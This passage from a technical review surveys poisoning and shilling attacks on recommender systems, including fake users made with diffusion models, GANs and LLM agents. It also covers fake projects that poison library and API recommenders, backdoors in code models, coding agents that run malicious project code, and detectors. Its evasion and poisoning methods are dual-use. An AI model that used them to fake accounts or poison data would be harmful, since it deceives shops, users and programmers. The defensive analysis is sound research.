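*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion attack called DLDA. An earlier diffusion attack, ToDA, used only the target item to steer generation, and Qiao and colleagues write that its fake users cluster unnaturally around that item.

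DLDA first trains a recommender on a random quarter of the data, which turns every user and item into a vector of 64 numbers. It then trains the diffusion model, which adds noise to the vectors of active users rather than to their ratings or clicks. Because the vectors are continuous, this avoids the trouble that GANs have with discrete data.

At every denoising step, the network also receives the target item's vector and that of a real user who chose the item. An attention mechanism sets how much of each to mix in. The item's vector pulls the fake user towards the target, and the real user's vector adds other tastes that tend to go with it.

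A second term in the training loss pushes the generated users apart:

$$L_{\text{disp}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\|m_i-m_j\|^2}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the network's internal representation of user *i*, and $\tau$ sets the distance over which the loss pushes users apart. A pair of users contributes 1 to the average if their representations are identical, 0.37 if the squared distance between them equals $\tau$, and almost nothing if they are far apart, so the loss falls as the users spread out.

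DLDA then turns each generated vector into a list of items. It scores every item against the vector, draws a list length at random from a Poisson distribution, keeps the items with the highest scores and adds the targets. The lengths vary less than those of real users' lists. If the mean were 50 items, about two thirds of the fake users would have between 43 and 57. The lists are also unusually consistent, because they contain exactly what a recommender would suggest to such a user, while real people choose some items that don't fit their taste.

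As with AUSH, no part of the loss measures the effect on recommendations. Qiao and colleagues tested that effect on MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M and Douban, adding one fake user for every 100 real ones. They attacked five recent recommenders, including LightGCN, which passes information along the graph of users and items, and EGCF, a related, simplified model. The table shows HR@50 for unpopular target items.

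| Dataset | Victim | Before | Random attack | AUSH | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | LightGCN | 1.01% | 1.70% | 1.58% | 2.20% |
| MovieLens 100K | EGCF | 2.69% | 2.56% | 2.80% | 2.95% |
| MovieLens 1M | LightGCN | 0.02% | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.30% |
| MovieLens 1M | EGCF | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.37% | 0.43% |
| Douban | LightGCN | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| Douban | EGCF | 0 | 0.03% | 0.70% | 1.82% |

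DLDA had the highest hit ratio in all 15 combinations of dataset and victim. AUSH, the only GAN in the comparison, came second in six combinations, but none of these were on MovieLens 100K, where even the random attack beat it against three of the five victims. The other baselines were the bandwagon attack and two attacks that use a model's gradients to optimise fake profiles, GSPAttack and CLeaR.

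DLDA consistently leads, but it has little effect on what people see. This version of MovieLens 100K has 1,447 films, so a randomly ranked film would appear in the top 50 for about 3.5% of users. DLDA pushed its targets above that level against only two of the five victim recommenders. On MovieLens 1M, where the random level is 1.4%, it never exceeded it. The gains on Douban are more meaningful because a randomly ranked item there would reach only 0.13% of users, while DLDA's targets reached between 0.29% and 2.12%.

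Removing the spreading term hardly changed the attack's strength on the MovieLens data. On MovieLens 100K, the hit ratio fell from 2.20% to 2.17%. On Douban, removing it made the attack stronger, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the fake users forming a tighter group.

### Too typical to be real

Qiao and colleagues compared the vectors of fake and real users on MovieLens 100K to measure how well the fake users were disguised. The distance in the table is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a user is from the average real user, adjusted for how much real users vary in each direction. The density score is high where real users are close together. The one-class SVM is a model trained only on real users, and it gives high scores to users it classifies as normal.

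| Measure | Real users | CLeaR | AUSH | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, mean | 1.63 | 1.59 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Distance, variance | 0.345 | 0.847 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Density score, mean | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Density score, variance | 0.122 | 0.319 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| One-class SVM score, mean | −2.3 | −2.6 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Qiao and colleagues treat a short distance and a high score as signs of good disguise. By that standard, AUSH beats DLDA on five of their seven measures. But real users do worse than both, because real people vary and many are unusual. DLDA's fake users sit closer to the centre than real users do, and their distances have about a twelfth of the variance. A detector that looks only for outliers would miss them, though one that looks for a cluster of suspiciously average accounts might not.

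One of the seven measures is the uncertainty of a classifier trained to separate fake users from real ones. It gives fake users no credit for being unusually typical. The classifier was most uncertain about CLeaR's fakes (0.52), followed by DLDA's (0.39) and AUSH's (0.24). Without the spreading term, DLDA's figure fell to 0.28, so the term seems to help. All of these figures are based on about nine fake users, equal to 1% of the 942 real users.

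### Fake users who write reviews

Some recommenders learn from the written reviews that shops publish. In *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) presented R-Trojan, a GAN attack that includes reviews. Like AUSH, it starts from real users, but it chooses them to suit the target item. For a guitar stand, it gives priority to people who have bought similar products, especially the most active ones, and leaves out those who already own the stand.

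An autoencoder then reconstructs each template user's ratings, and R-Trojan keeps the items whose reconstructed rating is closest to the real one. Rounding the reconstructed ratings will usually restore the originals, so these profiles are still largely copies. They would be harder to trace than AUSH's, because a profile for Amazon's musical instruments has only about seven ratings.

Yang and colleagues generate the reviews with GPT-2, an early transformer language model that they trained further on real reviews. The prompt combines the product's name with a verdict that matches the star rating, from "Very Poor" to "Excellent". The discriminator takes both the ratings and the reviews as input. A surrogate recommender that also uses reviews provides the generator with feedback on how well the attack is working.

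GPT-2's reviews were often incoherent. For example, a three-star review of a sushi restaurant called the sushi the best in the area. The same group's next attack, RAGAN, uses a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gives it real reviews to imitate (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*). The program finds products whose pictures resemble those of the product under review, takes reviews with the same star rating, and prioritizes those that cover the most of the product's description. It puts three of them, from different customers, into the prompt, along with a random instruction about style, such as writing as somebody who cares about price. The designers call this part of RAGAN the jailbreaker, after jailbreaking, which means prompting a language model into a use that its safeguards should prevent.

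Both attacks used the same datasets and victims, and the number of fake users was 3% of the number of real ones. The table gives HR@10 on Amazon's musical instruments dataset, which had 1,429 users and 900 products. TrialAttack is another GAN attack that uses a surrogate, and NCF is a neural version of collaborative filtering.

| Attack | WRMF | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
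| DCGAN | 36.0% | 18.1% | 9.7% |
| AUSH | 37.8% | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| Leg-UP | 46.8% | 24.4% | 14.4% |
| TrialAttack | 48.0% | 27.1% | 13.6% |
| R-Trojan | 55.3% | 33.8% | 18.6% |
| RAGAN, with half the data | 57.8% | 39.0% | 22.0% |
| RAGAN | 63.1% | 42.1% | 25.7% |

Christakopoulou and Banerjee's attack, listed as DCGAN, beat the random attack here and in every other combination of victim and dataset. It had almost no effect in Lin and colleagues' tests, which strengthens the suspicion that many of its fake accounts in those tests never promoted the target.

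Yang and colleagues attribute R-Trojan's lead to its reviews, but none of these three victim models takes reviews as input. The researchers also reduced the fake ratings to clicks before training the victims, so each fake user could affect them only through its selection of items. The review text could influence that selection only indirectly, through the surrogate's feedback to the generator. R-Trojan's choice of templates could explain its lead just as well, since AUSH and Leg-UP pick theirs at random, and the researchers did not test R-Trojan without its reviews.

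RAGAN provides somewhat better evidence that the text matters. Without the retrieved examples, its hit ratio fell from 63.1% to 55.8% on WRMF and from 25.7% to 19.7% on LightGCN, with the template method unchanged. The published tables give no error margins, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

Review text affects DeepCoNN much more directly, because this recommender represents each product by all the reviews written about it. No user had the target instrument in their top ten before the attack. With fake accounts equal to 0.5% of the real ones, or about seven accounts, RAGAN put the instrument in the top ten for 33% of users and R-Trojan for 12%. The average product in this dataset has about 11 reviews, so seven fake ones can make up a large part of the text DeepCoNN uses for a product.

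The evidence that the fake users resemble real ones is much weaker. For both attacks, Yang and colleagues plotted real and fake users on a two-dimensional map and found that they overlapped. But the map's coordinates came from the attack's own discriminator, which the generator was trained to fool. For RAGAN, they also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, and the team took this to mean that they were more natural. But real customers make spelling mistakes and go off topic, so a very predictable review could look suspicious.

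Another weakness is that RAGAN, as Yang and colleagues describe it, draws a random style for each review rather than for each account. One account might therefore post one review that sounds like a teenager's and another that sounds like a grandparent's. Each review could pass inspection alone, but together they would not seem to come from one person.

### Ratings that fit an age and an occupation

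Some recommenders also use details that customers enter about themselves, such as age, gender and occupation. Wang and Du (2025) extended Leg-UP for these systems in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*. Their model takes the attributes from real users and generates only the ratings to go with them, although they describe it as generating both. Generating the attributes as well would have required too much computation.

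The attributes enter the generator's last layers, where they scale and shift the values the network is processing. The discriminator then checks whether the ratings are believable for a person with those attributes. If real students and retirees rate different films, the generator has to learn that difference.

Wang and Du also replaced Leg-UP's generator, which usually made its most effective fake users in the first few rounds of training and then got worse. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed user. They trained it in a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives a score instead of a probability and whose training limits how steeply the score can change. Performance no longer declined from round to round, so training can be made steadier without diffusion.

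The experiments on MovieLens 100K added 50 fake users with at most 36 ratings each. The best result was for a film that had been in no user's top five before the attack. The older GAN put it in the top five for 30% of users, and the new versions for 52% and 57%.

These results depended heavily on how the victim recommender used the attributes. Wang and Du tested two versions of NeuMF on a sample of MovieLens 1M. When the model merged ratings and attributes at the start, the attack reached 41% of users. When the model also fed the attributes separately into the final prediction, the attack reached 0.3%, because the model relied less on the ratings that the attacker had supplied. The fake profiles also failed against recommenders that used ratings alone, so adding attributes did not make the attack stronger in general.

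Wang and Du tested the disguise by giving ECOD, a general outlier detector, each user's attributes and a summary of their ratings. Its AUC was between 0.26 and 0.30 for the new fake users, compared with 0.61 for one version of the older GAN. They took the low values as a sign of good disguise but, as with IndirectAD, reversing the detector's ranking would raise the AUC, in this case to between 0.70 and 0.74. An operator who knows to look for users who seem too normal could therefore separate the new fakes more easily than the old ones. DLDA's fake users had the same flaw.

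Another of Wang and Du's experiments is relevant to R-Trojan and RAGAN, which both take templates from people with similar tastes. Using ratings alone, they picked templates from the groups of users most favorable to the target film. For one version of the attack, this raised the hit ratio from 13% to 21%, but it also raised the share of fake users that a detector caught from 29% to 78%. They concluded that the fake users had become too similar to each other.

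### Agents that act as customers

All the earlier attacks in this section need a large sample of real users' histories. Agent4SR, the system in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, replaces those histories with information about people and products that a language model learned in training. It needs the target item's title and category, and the items the site shows to the attack's fake accounts.

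Each fake user in Agent4SR is an agent, a language model with a written character and a memory. Agent4SR bases the character on the target item. If the target is a large curved monitor, the model describes a person who might love it, including their age, occupation, interests and how often they post reviews. The program then uses a second prompt to check whether this person would really like the monitor, and writes a new character if the answer is no. Finally, the model selects a varied group from a larger pool of candidates.

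The agent gives the target the top rating and looks through batches of other products. It picks those that suit its character and rates them, consulting its memory of its most recent actions and its past actions on similar products. This memory is meant to provide the consistency that RAGAN's accounts may lack.

When an agent reviews another product, it mentions features that the product shares with the target. For example, a review of a game controller includes phrases about "peripheral devices" and an immersive experience, which also fit the target, a monitor. A recommender that uses review text may then associate the two products and suggest the monitor to people who like the controller.

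Agent4SR was run with GPT-4o-mini and tested on three Amazon datasets, with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. The table shows HR@10, with the best result from a hand-written attack in brackets. For the two-tower models, which read both reviews and ratings, some of the hand-written attacks were given reviews in R-Trojan's style.

| Victim | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
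| NMF | 18.9% (18.9%) | 6.2% (3.2%) | 9.3% (11.6%) |
| Neural NMF | 5.5% (4.4%) | 2.3% (1.4%) | 18.9% (15.8%) |
| Two-tower, early fusion | 1.1% (0.7%) | 0.3% (0.3%) | 2.7% (2.3%) |
| Two-tower, late fusion | 0.6% (0.6%) | 0.3% (0.3%) | 2.1% (2.1%) |

Agent4SR usually matched or beat the old recipes while using less data, which is its main achievement. The comparison included no complete GAN attack, so Agent4SR's strength relative to AUSH or Leg-UP is unknown.

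Agent4SR's reviews had little effect. On the models that read text, the attack put a pet product in the top ten for 2.1% and 2.7% of users, compared with 1.9% for a random ranking. On the book data, with early fusion, replacing the reviews with random vectors lowered the hit ratio from 1.12% to 0.72%. Reviews had a far larger effect on DeepCoNN in RAGAN's tests, so the danger from fake text seems to depend mostly on how a recommender uses it.

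Two detectors did worse on Agent4SR's users than on fake users from the hand-written attacks. Both detectors used only ratings, and the study did not cover the detection of machine-written text.

### More to disguise, more to check

None of these studies tested fake users' reviews with an independent detector that reads text, so there is no good evidence that reviews make fake users harder to detect. They might make them easier to detect. Agent4SR's method places the target's features in reviews of many other products, and an operator could search for accounts that repeatedly mention the same few features. SemanticShield, which checks whether one person could plausibly have chosen all the items in a history, could in principle also check whether one person could have written all the reviews.

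Work from 2026 supports part of this concern. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that agents working separately from one shared prompt recipe can leave repeated patterns. Their system, AGAS, uses a coordinator that gives accounts different roles, pauses some of them and slows the campaign when the site seems to be filtering their activity. They report that AGAS promotes items more strongly than earlier attacks and makes detectors less effective. The attack relies on the accounts' choices of items, not on written reviews.

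AGAS also keeps a suspicion score for each of its fake accounts. The score rises with the share of extreme ratings, a high rating for the target, and the share of items that at least two other fake users have rated. An operator could look for the same signs, but this would be harder without knowing, as the attacker does, which accounts are fake and which item they promote.

Detecting manipulated text has also proved difficult. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAgent*, studied a related attack in which sellers rewrite their product descriptions to influence recommenders built on language models. They found that existing text detectors, including those based on perplexity, tended either to flag almost nothing or to catch attacks but raise too many false alarms. Their alternative is a language model that compares honest and manipulated descriptions, reviews batches of its mistakes and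 revises its rules to improve them. They report that it outperformed the existing detectors, but it learns from labelled examples, which a shop has only after it has caught some attackers.

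## Fake projects and usage records aimed at software recommenders

Programmers build much of their software from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing a chart. A program uses a library by calling the functions in its API (application programming interface). Some programming tools recommend a library to add to a project or an API function to call next. These tools learn from public code, much of it on GitHub, where anyone can publish a project, so an attacker can try to poison them with fake projects. The possible harm is greater than on a film site, because a programmer who accepts a malicious library runs the attacker's code.

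Many of these tools use collaborative filtering, treating projects as users and libraries as items. A project's profile is a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each library it uses. For a new project, the recommender finds the *k* existing projects with the most similar rows and suggests other libraries they use. CrossRec, published in 2020, works this way. LibRec, from 2013, combines the same idea with rules about which libraries tend to occur together.

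### Fake projects made of popular libraries

Nguyen, Di Ruscio and colleagues attacked both systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). Di Sipio, a member of the team, gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *Conceptualization and Development of ML-based Recommender Systems for Software Engineering*. The researchers took 1,200 GitHub projects that used 13,497 libraries between them, and invented a library that none of the projects used. Each fake project consisted of the invented library and 3 to 10 fillers drawn at random from the most popular libraries.

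The researchers wrote this rule by hand, without a GAN. They thought older methods of making fake profiles were unsuitable because those methods assign star ratings, but their rule is close to a bandwagon attack without the ratings.

A fake project that lists a few popular libraries can easily become a neighbour of many projects. Suppose a recommender is given six of a new project's libraries and measures similarity as the number of libraries two projects share, divided by the number of distinct libraries they use in total. A fake project with ten libraries, three of them shared, scores 3/13, or 0.23. A real project with 40 libraries, five of them shared, scores 5/41, or 0.12. The fake project ranks higher although it shares fewer libraries with the new one. Each fake neighbour then adds support for the same invented library, while the real neighbours support a variety of other libraries.

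Library recommenders also tend to favour libraries that many developers already use, as Di Ruscio and Di Penta note in a study of this bias. This makes them more likely to recommend a library that suddenly appears in dozens of projects.

For each test project, the researchers gave the recommender half of the project's libraries and checked whether it suggested the invented one. The hit ratio was zero before the attack, since no real project used the invented library. The table shows the hit ratio for the top ten suggestions (HR@10), with fake projects equal to 5% (about 60) or 10% (about 120) of the total.

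| Recommender | Fake projects | Neighbours (*k*) | 4 fillers | 6 fillers | 10 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibRec | 5% | 5 | 15.4% | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| LibRec | 5% | 20 | 17.7% | 31.6% | 63.7% |
| LibRec | 10% | 5 | 24.7% | 24.0% | – |
| LibRec | 10% | 20 | 44.3% | 54.7% | – |
| CrossRec | 5% | 5 | 15.8% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| CrossRec | 5% | 20 | 13.5% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| CrossRec | 10% | 5 | 34.6% | 26.7% | 21.0% |
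| CrossRec | 10% | 20 | 42.4% | 45.7% | 43.1% |

The table omits two results for LibRec because the published figures look like copying errors. They are identical to CrossRec's.

The attack worked in every setting, and the lowest hit ratio in the top ten was 10.3%. An attacker would still benefit from knowing the system, because ten fillers worked much better than four against LibRec with 20 neighbours but worse against CrossRec with five neighbours. The researchers concluded that a small number of fillers is more dangerous to CrossRec, but this depends on the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours and 5% fake projects, CrossRec's hit ratio rose from 11.2% with three fillers to 20.7% with six.

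Like GOAT, the attack had little effect on accuracy. Adding the fake projects changed the share of test projects that received at least one correct suggestion by an average of 2.6% for LibRec and 2% for CrossRec.

These results are good evidence that fake projects can change library recommendations, but weak evidence about whether a check would catch the fake projects. The researchers ran no detector, and in each experiment every fake project had the same number of libraries, nearly all of them popular. The attacks are also large, since 5% would mean 5,000 fake projects for a recommender trained on 100,000.

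### API calls planted in real apps

*Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems*, a second study from 2021 by Nguyen, Di Sipio and colleagues, examined tools that recommend API calls. UP-Miner groups sequences of calls that often occur together. PAM uses a probabilistic model to find the most likely patterns of calls. FOCUS looks for similar projects, as CrossRec does, and can recommend example code as well as single calls.

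This time the researchers altered real projects instead of inventing new ones. They had data on 2,600 Android apps, which used 26,852 different API calls. They randomly chose between 5% and 20% of the apps and added one or two fake calls to between 40% and 60% of the methods (named blocks of code) in each chosen app. They again followed fixed rules and used no GAN. UP-Miner and PAM could not handle the full dataset, so the researchers tested them on 500 apps.

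The table shows the share of test projects that received a fake call when the altered apps had one in half of their methods.

| Altered apps | UP-Miner, HR@5 | HR@20 | PAM, HR@5 | HR@20 | FOCUS, HR@5 | HR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 23.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 15% | 21.3% | 32.6% | 14.8% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 26.6% | 40.9% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 19.2% |

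With lists of 20 recommendations, PAM's hit ratio equalled the share of altered apps in all 24 settings. Di Sipio says the settings made little difference because PAM favours frequent calls. But the figures may match because the hits were the altered apps themselves. By Di Sipio's account, the team added the fake calls to the dataset before dividing it into training and test sets, so some test apps probably contained the fake calls already. If PAM recommended the calls only to those apps, the attack did not affect any clean apps.

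The same doubt applies to FOCUS. With fake calls in 60% of the methods, its HR@20 was 4.8%, 9.9%, 14.9% and 20.3% for the four attack sizes, again almost the same as the share of altered apps. The attack on UP-Miner clearly reached clean apps. When the researchers altered 20% of the apps, 40.9% of apps received a fake call, so at least a quarter of the clean apps must have received one, even if every altered app did.

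Others have repeated the study's conclusion. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a review of attacks on code models, reports that UP-Miner and PAM gave false API calls to a considerable number of projects when only 10% of the training data was altered. This claim is well supported for UP-Miner but uncertain for PAM. The study's team published its datasets and instructions for repeating the experiments in *A Replication of Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems* (2021), so other researchers could count the hits among clean apps separately.

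Planting more fake calls did not always help the attack. With 20% of apps altered and fake calls in half their methods, using two fake calls instead of one reduced UP-Miner's HR@5 from 26.6% to 3.2%, and its HR@20 from 40.9% to 33.6%. Di Sipio describes the results for one and two calls as comparable, which is fair for the longer lists but not for the top five.

Before running these experiments, the team searched 7,076 papers published between 2016 and 2020 in 14 software engineering journals and conferences and found none about attacks on API recommenders. Nguyen (2025) still listed one defence, training classifiers to recognise fake projects, as future work in the September lecture slides *GenAI and AI Agents in Software Engineering*.

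### Service records invented by a GAN

Researchers have also used GANs to attack recommenders that suggest cloud APIs, which are services that a program calls over the internet, for example to process a payment or fetch a weather forecast. Many providers offer similar services, so some recommenders compare them by quality of service (QoS), such as how quickly they respond. Since each user has tried only a few services, the recommender predicts the missing response times from other users' records, much as a film recommender predicts ratings.

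In *Poisoning QoS-aware cloud API recommender system with generative adversarial network attack* (2024), Chen, Bao and colleagues trained a GAN on real users' quality-of-service (QoS) records to generate fake users. They tested the attack on twelve recommendation methods of four types and report that it was effective and better at avoiding detection.

Response times suit a GAN better than star ratings do, because they are continuous and need no rounding. But the generator also has to produce a realistic pattern of which services each fake user has called, and those are still yes-or-no choices.

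The same group had already built a detector. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Data poisoning attack detection approach for quality of service aware cloud API recommender system*. It combines three kinds of evidence about each user:

- The user's position in a network that links similar users.
- A compressed summary of the user's QoS records, produced by an autoencoder.
- How far the user's values deviate from the average.

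A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then uses all three to label the user real or fake. The network can reveal a group of fake users who resemble each other even if each one looks normal. But the classifier learns from labelled examples, so how well it detects fake users from a new generator depends partly on how closely they resemble those in its training data.

Later work by the group gives some reason to doubt how strong the GAN attack was. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning attack on quality of service aware cloud API recommender system*, describe fake users from existing methods as ineffective and easy to detect. They improved the GAN by clustering the data and then learning the patterns within each cluster, and by adding a surrogate recommender, as Leg-UP does.

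The group has since moved to diffusion models. *One-step Reconstruction Diffusion Model-based Poisoning Attack* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PDPA, which models users' response times and their choices of services separately, then selects fake users who would be likely to call the target service anyway. The researchers tested it on the response times of 5,825 services for 339 users. The table shows the average prediction error, in seconds, for six victim models. The comparison included AUSH but not the group's own GANs.

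| Victim model | No attack | Average attack | AUSH | PDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.663 | 0.680 | 0.679 | 0.699 |
| MLP | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| DeepFM | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.539 |
| AFM | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| DCN | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.560 |
| XSimGCL | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.912 |

PDPA raised the error more than AUSH did on every model, but never to more than 9% above the error without an attack. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the random attack, which the table omits, lowered AFM's error from 0.771 to 0.757. The results for XSimGCL mean little because the average response time in this dataset is 0.909 seconds, so a model that predicted zero for every service would do about as well as XSimGCL did before the attack.

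A larger average error also doesn't show what happened to the target service. PDPA gives the target the highest possible value, which for response times means the slowest, so the attack probably demotes it. Confirming this would require measuring how often the recommender suggested the service before and after the attack.

Tan and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of fake users that a detector catches with the share of flagged users who are fake. A perfect detector scores 1. At the smaller of two attack sizes, four detectors scored 0.90 to 0.94 against the average attack, 0.77 to 0.87 against AUSH and 0.76 to 0.85 against PDPA. If these scores refer to the fake users alone, the least successful detector caught at least 60% of PDPA's fake users. But some software averages the F1 score over real and fake users. With 34 fake users and 339 real ones, a detector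 that flagged nobody would then score about 0.87, so the results would be very weak evidence of how well the detectors worked.

### What a fake project would need

The cloud API attacks use invented measurements, which give an operator little else to check. But a fake project has to be believable as software, so its libraries should make sense together, its code should compile into a working program, and its history should be credible.

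A GAN trained on a table of projects and the libraries they use could imitate how real projects combine libraries. Fillers drawn at random from a list of popular libraries might put two rival logging libraries and an Android component into a program meant for a web server. A GAN might learn that real projects rarely combine these. It would have little data to learn from, since the table in the first study has 13,497 columns and only 1,200 rows.

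The table is also likely to be very sparse. *Third-Party Library Recommendations Through Robust Similarity* cites an average of about 12 libraries per Android app. If the 1,200 projects had a similar number, more than 99.9% of the table would be blank, compared with 93.7% for MovieLens 100K. Comparing real and fake projects one library at a time would then reveal even less than the film-by-film comparison did, because even a set of fake projects with no libraries would have an average total variation distance of only 12/13,497, or about 0.0009, from the real ones.

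An attacker could also copy a real project's list of libraries and add the target library, much as AUSH copies a real user's ratings. A search for near-duplicates would be less conclusive here than on a film site. Programmers often start from a template or a copy of someone else's project, so many genuine projects have nearly identical lists.

A table of libraries contains no code, so a GAN trained on one cannot produce a project that builds. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the fake projects directly to the recommender's data, which came from the files where Java projects declare their libraries. They did not publish anything on GitHub. An operator could exclude fake projects that are only lists by requiring each project to build and checking that its code uses the libraries it declares, though this takes far more computing than reading one file per project. With this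 check, the attacker would also have to publish the target library, or projects that depend on it would fail to build.

No study seems to have generated whole projects, with a GAN or any other model, to attack a library recommender. Language models would be a more obvious tool than GANs, since they already write working code. An attacker could also alter copies of real projects, as the API study assumes. But that study changed only the data extracted from the apps, so it did not test whether the altered apps would still build.

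A credible project history is harder to imitate from a table, because a real project accumulates changes, contributors and bug reports over months or years, and its contributors usually have histories of their own. Operators often select projects for training by popularity, such as the number of stars from GitHub users, but popularity is weak evidence that a project is trustworthy. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to campaigns that gave malicious projects fake stars, and to trusted projects that attackers altered after taking over a maintainer's account. A check for invented histories would miss the hijacked projects because their histories are real.

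Newer recommenders use more of this history. *LibRec* (2025), which is unrelated to the older system of the same name, uses a language model to recommend replacements for a library. It reads the notes programmers attach to their code changes to infer why earlier projects switched libraries. To influence such a system, a fake project would need believable explanations for its changes as well as a believable list of libraries.

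### Poisoned code models and coding agents

Other researchers have studied poisoning models that learn from code itself, including those that complete or repair it. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) altered a small part of the training data so that a model gave the answer the attacker wanted when its input contained a particular pattern, and worked normally otherwise. With 2% of the training data altered, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on average across models that find faults, recognise duplicated code or repair bugs.

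Li and colleagues altered code using hand-written rules and a language model. The altered code still compiled, which a GAN that works on a table of libraries could not achieve. They also built a detector that looks for pieces of code with an unusually large and harmful influence on a model's output. In the best case, it found all the altered examples.

Coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks on their own, may run malicious code that they find in the project they are working on, so an attacker does not need to change their training data. Zhu and colleagues ran 1,920 trials on 20 real projects, using OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of trials when the task was to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. A single convincing project can be enough for such an attack, whereas the smallest attack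 on LibRec used about 60.

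## What detectors catch and miss

A generator trained on ratings can learn to imitate only ratings. The operator of a recommender also knows when each account rated each item, in what order, and which other accounts rated the same items. Detectors differ mainly in which of these signals they use. Their performance is measured by the detection rate, the share of fake accounts flagged, and the false-alarm rate, the share of real users flagged.

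### When almost everyone is real

Suppose a shop has one million accounts, of which 5,000 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users sounds good. It flags 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 real ones, so only 31% of the 14,450 flagged accounts are fake. This share is the detector's precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of all accounts that are fake. To reach a precision of 90% with the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.05%, or about one real user in 2,000.

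Deleting every flagged account would therefore remove nearly 10,000 real histories from this shop's data. Cheng and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of filtering, because a detector tuned to catch more fakes also removes more genuine data, leaving less to train the recommender on.

The usual datasets are too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough. In MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users, the smallest nonzero false-alarm rate a test can measure is about 0.11%. Small samples also weaken claims that an attack escapes detection. A detector that catches none of 50 fakes could still catch nearly 6% of such fakes overall, at the 95% confidence level.

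### Statistics of single profiles

The oldest detectors reduce each account to a few numbers, such as how many items it rated and how far its ratings lie from the average. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, trace this approach to 2005. One of the standard numbers gives extra weight to unusual ratings of obscure items:

$$\text{WDMA}_u=\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{l_i^2}$$

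Here $n_u$ is the number of items user *u* has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item *i*'s average rating, and $l_i$ is its number of ratings.

A large attack can defeat this measure by moving the average. If a film has ten ratings that average 2 and one fake user gives it 5, the average becomes 2.27 and the fake rating is 2.73 above it. If fifty fake users give it 5, the average becomes 4.5. Each fake rating is then only 0.5 from the average, while an honest rating of 2 is 2.5 away, so honest viewers look more suspicious than fake ones. An operator can avoid this by calculating averages from older ratings.

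Generators imitate this kind of signal best, especially when they copy most of a profile from a real user. The remaining clues, such as profiles of equal length or suspiciously typical tastes, are visible only when the fake profiles are examined together.

### Suspicion that spreads from known fakes

*Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a detector that works without knowledge of the attacker's strategy. It became the standard test for generated profiles, and the papers on AUSH, Leg-UP, IndirectAD and AlignPoison all used it.

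The detector starts from a few accounts known to be fake and spreads suspicion through the graph that links users to the items they rated. A simplified version repeats two averages:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{u\in U_i}s_u,\qquad s_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}s_i$$

An item's suspicion $s_i$ is the average suspicion of the users $U_i$ who rated it, and a user's suspicion $s_u$ is the average suspicion of the items $I_u$ they rated. The known fakes keep a suspicion of 1 throughout.

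Suppose 50 fake and 10 real users have rated the target film, and the operator has already identified 10 of the fakes. If those 10 start with a suspicion score of 1 and everyone else starts at 0, the film's first score is 10/60, or 0.17. The target then adds 0.17/94, or 0.0018, to the score of an undiscovered fake user with 94 ratings. If all the fakes used the same filler films, those films would look suspicious too. AUSH takes its fillers from a different real user each time, so its fakes have little in common besides the target and three selected films. The generator doesn't hide this overlap, but the fillers dilute its effect on each fake user's score.

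This detector needs some labelled users to start from, as Cheng and colleagues point out, though researchers often call it unsupervised. An operator facing a new attack may not have any labelled users.

Li and colleagues report that SemanticShield, the language-model detector introduced earlier, caught 95% of fake users on average on MovieLens 1M, but only 27% of those from one attack on the Amazon clothing data. On MovieLens, the 95% amounts to 57 of 60 fake users, but the detector also wrongly flagged about 96 real ones.

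### Accounts that act together

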